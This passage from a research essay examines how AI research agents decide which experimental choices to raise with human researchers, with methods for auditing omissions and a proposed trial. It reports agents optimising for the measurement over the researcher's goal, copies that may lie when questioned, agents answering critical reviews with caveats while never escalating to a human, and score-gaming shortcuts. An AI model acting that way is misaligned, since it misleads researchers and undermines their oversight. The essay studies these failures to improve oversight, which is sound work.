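Arcadia's team found the misbehaviour through its check-ins, in which it questions a copy of an agent partway through a run. Another model then scores the answers and the agent's behaviour from 0 (the agent cares only about the measurement) to 100 (it cares only about the result the researcher wants). The copies were often surprisingly frank, and drops in this score led the team to the agents described above. The check-ins also found good work in the rerun of the blog post task, which the researcher had written off entirely, including the stretch of real data collection.

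A researcher could use the same method to look for missed escalations by asking a copy of her agent which choices so far might change the finding, and which of those the agent hasn't raised with her. This might help even if the agent hadn't noticed some of those choices, since a direct question can prompt a model to look for them.

However, the team warns that the copy may lie. The wording of a question can also influence the answer. One check-in question asks whether the agent would behave differently without competition, and a reader of the team's account objected that this is a strong hint about what the questioner suspects. An agent's actions are better evidence than its description of them. For example, ten near-identical submissions in a row look suspicious whatever the copy answers.

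Even an honest agent may write questions that a researcher can't understand. The agents' descriptions of their work became harder to follow during every run. The team quotes a submission from the backdoor run whose title began "Held-out data point: meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0". If an agent had asked about the scoring threshold in this style, it would have put the choice to the researcher, but the researcher couldn't have made a real decision. One safeguard would be to show the question to a copy of the model that hasn't seen the run. If the copy can't explain what each option means, the agent should rewrite the question.

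### Why a reviewer may not notice the omission

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' errors may be harder to find than human ones. Most concern future systems, but they apply well to how agents choose what to flag.

Training on human approval tends to remove only the mistakes that people notice. If developers rewarded agents for asking questions that users find sensible, the agents would learn to raise choices that look important, such as which base model to use. They would learn much less about raising choices that look trivial but matter, because users don't complain when an agent fails to ask a question they didn't know it should ask.

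Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tests whether a model is secretly pursuing its own aims and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the model can see the file name, the choice is consequential because the name reveals the test. Yet the invented experiment counts file names among its 392 harmless choices, and few reviewers would think to check them.

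Agents may produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. They may also eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow, so an agent might be right that a choice matters but unable to explain why. Different agents may also make the same mistakes because they share training data, methods or an underlying model. If ten agents all use a threshold of 7 without comment, a reviewer may mistake this for ten independent confirmations that the threshold didn't require a decision.

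### Giving the selection to another model

One way to reduce the circularity is to have a different agent look for the choices. Edwards and Schuster (2026) tried this in *Ask or Assume?* on coding tasks with some of the instructions removed. Their system, which separates detecting missing information from writing code, solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system also asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that Trinh and colleagues avoided because models have memorised many of its problems. An agent that remembers the solution has less need to ask, so the gap may be different on new tasks.

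*CONTRA* (2026) reports that this system still often misses necessary questions. Its own method searches broadly for possible questions and then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions per task, this method struck the best balance between recall and precision for all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. The same two steps would make sense for an experiment: one model could list every fork it can find in the code and transcript, regardless of importance, and another could estimate which of them might change the finding.

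How much a second model adds depends on whether it misses the same things. In the database tasks of Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 39% of the gaps and GPT-5.4 missed 77%. If the misses were independent, the two models together would miss

$$0.39 \times 0.77 \approx 0.30,$$

or 30% of the gaps. If GPT-5.4 also missed every gap that Opus missed, the figure would stay at 39%, and the researcher would get extra false alarms for nothing.

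Two models from the same family are especially likely to share blind spots. When nearly all of Gao and Xiao's OpenAI agents counted shares, another OpenAI model might well not have questioned that choice. Using a model from a different company should help, but it won't catch everything. In the tests by Stoisser and colleagues, nearly all the models from three companies failed to mention the missing scoring rule.

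The second model should send its list directly to the researcher. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a 2026 report on two long research runs, the agents had to send their papers to AI reviewers. When the reviews were negative, the agents added caveats to their findings and kept pursuing the same unpromising directions. An executor warned about its scoring threshold could likewise add a caveat to its report and never put the choice to a human.

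### Flags that humans set in advance

Before the run, people can list the choices that the agent must ask about, so that it doesn't have to judge whether those choices matter. A general list can also cover choices that a particular researcher didn't foresee. The one in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* includes how to treat refusals and missing responses, when to retry a failed response, and whether to disclose pilot runs. The invented researcher didn't know that her method would make the model evasive, but if she had copied this list into her brief, the agent would have had to ask about refusals.

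The agent still has to recognise that its situation matches an item on the list. For example, it might not think of a vague answer as a refusal. Recognising a match is easier than judging how much a choice matters, though, and a second model or a simple code search could check some of the matches. The bigger limitation is that people can only list choices they have thought of, so mistakes like the revealing file name would probably get through.

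### Training agents to speak up

Trinh and colleagues show that training can make agents better at asking questions. They trained the model Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks. It gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and received a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. Both recall and precision improved on 30 tasks it hadn't seen. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about when to ask.

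This method requires a list of the real gaps, and nobody has such a list for a new experiment. A multiverse analysis of finished experiments could supply part of one, but an agent trained on it might learn to overlook the options the analysis left out.

Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained models to report their own covert misbehaviour, which greatly reduced how often harmful actions went undetected (*Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, published by OpenAI). This training is unlikely to help with honest oversights, because an agent that sincerely regards choosing a threshold of 7 as a technicality has no misbehaviour to report.

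### Random checks of what the agent didn't raise

The researcher can also check a random sample of the choices the agent made without consulting her. This works whatever the agent's reason for not raising a choice, and it lets her estimate how often the agent fails to raise one that matters. But the estimate is much less precise than one might expect.

The agent with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% raised about 46 of the 400 choices in the invented experiment, which leaves 354. Suppose that the researcher checks 60 of these at random and finds nothing that she should have decided. If a share $q$ of the unflagged choices were consequential, the probability of 60 clean checks would be about

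$$(1-q)^{60}.$$

This is 5% when

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049.$$

Since 4.9% of 354 is about 17, she can be 95% confident only that the agent missed no more than about 17 consequential choices. That is twice as many as the experiment contains. (The formula treats the checks as independent. Because she never checks the same choice twice, the exact limit is slightly lower, at 15.)

An agent with 90% recall would miss about one of the eight. If it missed exactly one, her 60 checks would have a 17% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, she would need to check 337 of the 354 choices, which is almost as much work as checking them all.

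She can do better by concentrating on the choices most likely to matter. Suppose 30 of the unflagged choices concern data, scoring, analysis, stopping or reporting. She could check all 30 and use her other 30 checks on a random sample of the remaining 324. If she finds no missed choices in that sample, the agent could still have missed about 30 among the 324, so her formal guarantee is weaker. But a missed choice is much more likely to be about scoring than about plot colours, and she has now checked every choice about scoring in the log.

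A lab can also learn more by pooling results from several runs. If it did 60 random checks in each of ten similar runs and all 600 were clean, the 95% limit would fall to 0.5% of unflagged choices, or fewer than two per run. This assumes that the agent and the type of experiment stay much the same, so a lab that switches to a new model has to start counting again.

Software that the agent doesn't control should draw the sample of logged choices for the researcher to check, and only after the agent has finished its log. Otherwise, the agent could take more care over the choices it expects her to check. To cover choices that the agent never logged, she could also sample from the numbers, filters and prompts in the code that ran.

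A clean check also means little if the researcher can't recognise a consequential choice. If she would spot only half of them, 60 clean checks are compatible with about 34 misses instead of 17. When an experiment takes little compute to rerun, software can try the other option and compare the findings, so she doesn't have to judge from the log entry whether a threshold of 7 matters.

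## Testing whether escalation improves the research

Random checks can show how often an agent fails to raise a consequential choice, but not whether asking a human improves the research, because the human may give a poor answer, or a good one that makes no difference.

### What to measure

A protocol works if it improves the research by more than it costs in reviewer time and delay. Five measures would show where a protocol succeeds or fails:

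| Measure | How to calculate it | What a poor result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Experts label the consequential choices in a finished run. Count the share that the agent escalated | The agent misses choices that matter |
| Changed decisions | Count the share of questions after which the agent did something it would not have done alone | The agent asks about choices it would have got right, or the reviewer copies its recommendations |
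| Changed findings | Rerun the experiment with the agent's own choice. Count the share of changed decisions that altered the finding or its meaning | The reviewer corrects things that don't matter |
| Reviewer time | Add up the time she spends reading and answering | The questions are too many or too hard to follow |
| Delay | Compare the finishing time with that of a run without questions | The agent waits when it could be working |

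To measure recall fairly, the experts have to label all the choices without knowing which ones the agent raised. Two experts should do this separately, since they may disagree. A run with 8 consequential choices gives only a rough estimate of recall, because each miss lowers it by 12.5 percentage points.

For the second measure, the agent must record what it would do alone, and it must do so before reading the human's answer. The default option isn't a good substitute for this record, since the agent may have picked it only because it was easy to undo.

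For the third measure, someone must define the finding before the run, for example as "the method lowers deception by at least 5 points". The effects of several choices can cancel each other out, so it's also worth reversing all of the human's changes together.

A changed finding isn't necessarily a better one. If the researcher in the invented experiment chose a threshold of 5 because it favours her own method, her answer would still count as both a changed decision and a changed finding. So someone else has to grade the finished research without knowing who made the choices.

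### Why a count of approvals shows nothing

An approval only shows that a human agreed to something. Suppose that two labs each have a human review their agents' choices for a month, with these invented results:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 40 |
| Approvals of the agent's choice | 97 | 25 |
| Changed decisions | 3 | 15 |
| Changed findings | 0 | 6 |
| Reviewer time | 25 hours | 20 hours |

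Lab A could report 97 human approvals, but its findings would have been the same if nobody had answered. Lab B's reviewers gave far fewer approvals but changed one finding for every 3.3 hours of work.

Records of who made each decision have a similar weakness. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how a team built a large language model with the help of AI agents. It draws on 769 task records from 56 participants and finds that agents often proposed methods and carried out revisions, while humans kept most of the final decisions. This shows who had authority on the project, but judging whether the humans used it well would require knowing what the agents would have decided and how that would have turned out.

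The same applies to the nine approvals at forks in the materials study by Fei and colleagues. One of them did change a finding, by correcting the claim about formate. But the AI auditor had already found that flaw, so a rule that automatically approved the auditor's requests would have had the same effect. The evidence is clearer for four of the other human inputs, three corrections and a constraint on the method. The system stored each one as a reusable instruction, and the problems did not come back.

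### Human ideas at the start of a run

Chen and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of human steering. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers for fixing seven of the study's ten alignment failures. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Each idea became the starting point for a new run. The agent had to implement the idea faithfully and try to improve it, but could switch to another method that clearly did better. In 30 other runs, the agents chose their own direction.

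A method's score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed, averaged across the tests so that failing to improve on even one gave a score of zero. Runs that started from human ideas did about as well as the others. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

For all seven failures, the best agent method also closed more of the gap than the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get there. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

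The comparison between the two sets of runs is fairer, but it could have missed a moderate benefit. With 30 runs in each set, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Both sets of agents also read the same survey of earlier research before starting, which may have given the unguided agents much of what the researchers knew.

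Four months earlier, Wen and colleagues had found that a starting direction helped a great deal. If $w$ is the accuracy of the weak model that acted as teacher, $s$ is the accuracy of the strong model it taught, and $c$ is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct answers, the score was

$$\frac{s-w}{c-w}.$$

A score of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different broad direction and let nine others choose freely. The agents given directions improved much faster and ended with a higher score, while the others soon converged on a few approaches.

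These results conflict less than they appear to. The directions that helped were deliberately vague, and the agents did much worse when Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The benefit may have come from having the agents try different approaches, not from any insight in the directions. Whether variety helps may also depend on the task or the model, because Chen and colleagues, who used a newer version of Claude, found no link between the variety of methods in a run and its results.

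Wen and colleagues also give some evidence against relying on human taste to choose ideas. Two of them spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, and succeeded with many approaches that the team had expected to fail. But when the team tried one of the best methods on a production version of Claude, the improvement was only half a point, which is within the noise.

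### Human input in the middle of a run

In Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, the subject is whether tools for looking inside a language model help people predict what it will do. The team also asked a coding agent to build a better prediction method. The agent ran 78 experiments in 25.5 hours, and the team recorded all 22 human inputs:

| Type of input | Number | What the humans did |
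|---|---|---|
| Setup and process | 15 | Set up the session, restarted the agent, reminded it to keep a log, let it edit shared files and confirmed a bug fix |
| Research suggestions | 3 | Twice encouraged bolder ideas, and once encouraged a technique the agent had considered |
| Code | 3 | Made the evaluation five times faster and confirmed another fix |
| Clarified rule | 1 | Told the agent that a method it had proposed was against the rules |

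One of the three research suggestions clearly helped. After 21 experiments, the agent was making small changes without making progress, and the team told it to "try more radical approaches". It responded with a new method, the first to beat the best existing tool on the development data. Nobody had suggested the method, and an automatic timer could have triggered the same message. A similar message almost seven hours later led to four and a half hours of failed experiments, and the technique the agent had set aside turned out not to help.

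Zhong and colleagues conclude that no human input pointed the agent towards a breakthrough. But some inputs that look administrative mattered, such as permission to edit shared files, which made several of the agent's improvements possible.

Of the 22 human inputs, the one that clarified a rule is the most interesting for escalation. The agent had proposed changing the inputs to the model it was studying to see how the model's answers changed. This might have raised the agent's accuracy, but its score would no longer have been comparable with those of the other tools. The human's answer kept the scores comparable, yet it would have looked useless or even harmful to anyone who judged the 22 inputs by their effect on the score.

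Human input seems to have made more difference in the ten-week project that *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* describes. Towards the end of the first phase, only six of 29 experiments succeeded, and those six raised accuracy by an average of 0.17 percentage points. The humans then gave the agent access to research papers, let it change the code more freely, and required it to base its ideas on earlier work or admit that it was guessing. In the next phase, the best accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%, and the share of experiments that changed the code rose from 5% to 76%.

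The humans made all these changes at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped, and there was no second run without them for comparison. More specific steering later on achieved less. The humans asked for bold ideas and suggested five example directions, and the agent tried versions of all five. Only two of its 18 experiments in that phase succeeded, for a total gain of 0.26 points, though the benchmark was also harder.

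The agent also had trouble following its own advice. During one unproductive stretch, it repeatedly wrote that it should move to a fundamentally different approach, then proposed another small variation. A human could have made it switch, but so could a rule requiring a new approach after a certain number of failures.

The humans' experience was more useful when the project moved to a larger model and a harder dataset. The agent kept the settings it had tuned before the move, and re-tested them only after a human told it to. One was mixup, which trains a model on blends of two examples. Turning it off had gained 0.68 points on the small dataset, but turning it on gained 0.77 points on the larger one. The agent hadn't raised this choice with a human, and probably hadn't noticed that the setting needed testing again after the move.

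### The dispute over human steering

Some researchers think that human steering adds little and slows the work. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, who cost $150 an hour in their study, compared with about $4 an hour in model fees for an agent. Wen and colleagues question whether research needs taste at all. They argue that if we judge a choice of direction purely by its results, trying a wide range of directions may work just as well. Another argument is that a lab that waits for human answers may fall behind one that doesn't.

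Supporters of human steering reply that experienced researchers know things that nobody has written down, such as which results look too good to be true. *Atria Dawn* argues that researchers use this experience to rule out unproductive attempts before anyone spends much on them, and that agents struggle to learn this skill because it requires recognising when an old lesson applies to a new problem. In exploratory research, there may be no score to show that a run has gone wrong. An agent that treats one early result as a general rule can spend days on work that depends on a mistake, and a human who sees only the final report learns little about the alternatives it didn't try.

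One reply from critics is that better models will soon make tools and procedures designed around the failings of current models obsolete. This is a good reason not to spend years perfecting an interface. It is a less convincing reason not to ask what a researcher means by deception, because that question doesn't arise from a failing of the model.

Another reply is that agents may acquire good research taste, and would then need no special supervision if they also reported honestly. But competent researchers differ in what they want to find out. In the invented experiment, one researcher might worry about lies and another about half-truths, and even an agent with excellent judgement would need to know which concerned the researcher it was working for. It might be able to infer this from her earlier papers, so better agents would probably need to ask less often. Supporters add that no lab would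 let even a good human researcher work for months without checking the results.

Critics also point out that abandoning the original goal can be the best thing a researcher does, if it leads to something more important. Escalation still allows this, because the agent can propose the new question and explain why it's better. The researcher then knows which question the results answer.

The argument about speed is strongest against protocols that make the agent stop and wait. If the agent can continue with a default option while the researcher sleeps, a question may take half an hour of her time without delaying the work.

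### Why clear scores favour the agents

Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different kinds of research. The strongest evidence for leaving agents alone comes from tasks where humans had already decided how to measure success. In all 60 runs that Chen and colleagues compared, the agents worked towards benchmarks that people had chosen and checked. The results suggest that a human idea adds little once people have set the benchmarks, but they don't show what would have happened if the agents had chosen the benchmarks too.

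A bad starting idea is also much easier to recover from than a bad decision about measurement. In those runs, training a model took about half an hour, and the agent could drop an idea if the score showed it hadn't worked. In the invented experiment, the agent can't tell from the score that a threshold of 7 was the wrong choice, because the threshold determines the score. If the agent chooses badly on Saturday, another day of searching will only produce methods that do well by the wrong standard.

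Even a task with a clear score can require human judgement about what the score means. On the maths problems in the study by Wen and colleagues, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On the coding problems, they ran the proposed solutions to see which ones worked. Both tricks give good scores without showing how to train a strong model from a weak one, which was the point of the research. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, so they used a dataset of chat responses for the main experiment instead and kept maths and coding for later checks.

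Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) warn in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that their results may not extend to open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on that kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), using questions from two unpublished projects. The agents handled the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both resulting studies.

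This is a reason not to judge agents only on tasks with a score, but it isn't evidence that escalation works. If someone had corrected their direction early on, the agents in the two failed studies might have written better papers, or they might have misused the advice, as they did with the AI reviewers' criticism.

### A trial with three groups

None of these projects compared runs in which an agent could put its choices to a human with otherwise identical runs in which it couldn't. A trial could do this by running the same tasks in three ways:

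- **No escalation.** The agent makes every choice itself.
- **The agent picks.** The agent decides which choices to put to a reviewer.
- **Experts pick.** A human expert reads the log during the run and decides which choices the reviewer should get.

All three groups would use the same model, brief, computing budget and question format. In the two groups with a reviewer, she would spend at most two hours on each run and wouldn't know who had picked the questions. Agents in every group, including the group without a reviewer, would list the choices they consider important. Otherwise, a benefit might come from making the agents think about their choices rather than from the reviewer's answers.

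An expert might need most of a day to read the log of a run with 400 choices. Few labs would pay for that routinely, so the trial should count the reading time separately. The trial includes the expert group to estimate how much escalation could improve the research if the right choices were escalated.

Half of the tasks should have a clear score that humans set in advance, and half should leave the measure open, like the invented brief that never defines deception. Before each task, the researcher who set it would write a private statement of what she wants to know and what would mislead her. She would then review the work, because nobody else can say what she meant. The organisers should randomise the order of the groups, because she would see the same task more than once and what she learns shouldn't always help the same group.

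Two other researchers would grade each report without knowing which group it came from. They would get the code, the data and the private statement, but no record of any questions to a human. They would judge whether the finding answers her question and whether the evidence supports it. Ideally, they would also guess the group, since graders who usually guess correctly aren't really blind.

Suppose the graders judge a share $Q_0$ of the reports sound without escalation, $Q_A$ when the agent picks and $Q_E$ when experts pick. If $Q_E$ is higher than $Q_0$, the share of the possible benefit that the agent achieves is

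$$\frac{Q_A-Q_0}{Q_E-Q_0}.$$

As an invented example, suppose the results are 50% at baseline, 58% when the agent selects which choices to escalate, and 70% when experts select them. The experts' selection adds 20 points and the agent's adds 8, or 40% of the possible benefit. The true potential could be larger, because the experts may miss choices too.

### Which results would favour each side

| Result | What it would suggest |
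|---|---|
| All three groups do equally well on both kinds of task | Human steering adds little, and the questions waste the reviewer's time |
| Only the experts' picks help | Human answers are valuable, but agents can't yet tell which choices need them |
| Both kinds of picks help about equally | Agents can be trusted to choose the questions, at least on tasks like these |
| Escalation helps only where the brief leaves the measure open | Each side of the dispute is right about a different kind of research |
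| Only the agent's picks help | Agents know where they need help better than an expert reading their logs |
| Reports get worse when a human answers | Reviewers are tired, lack context, or favour the result they want |

The organisers should decide before the trial what "equally well" means, because a small trial could easily find no significant difference even if escalation is worth having. If half of the reports are sound without escalation, the trial needs about 93 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. At the $22 per agent-hour that Wen and colleagues paid, 279 runs of 48 hours across the three groups would cost about $295,000, and the graders would have to read every report twice.

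But escalation could be worthwhile with a much smaller benefit. If an unsound finding wastes 40 hours of the researcher's time and answering questions takes her two hours per run, escalation breaks even when it prevents one unsound finding in 20 runs. Detecting that rise of 5 percentage points would take more than 1,500 runs in each group. The trial would support sceptics of escalation only if it ruled out a benefit of that size.

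To look for small benefits with less compute, researchers can copy a run whenever a human's answer changes a decision. One copy continues with the agent's original choice and the other with the human's, so the two are identical up to that decision. In the invented experiment, this would take about a minute for the scoring threshold and six hours for the data filter. If the agent has many choices left to make, each option needs several copies because the agent's later choices will vary by chance.

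Copying a run at each changed decision also directly measures how often the change alters the finding, and blind graders can compare the two versions. Copying can't measure the effect of delay, or of choices that nobody raised. The organisers could start with a few dozen complete runs, copy them at every changed decision, and use the results to decide whether a larger trial is worth the money.
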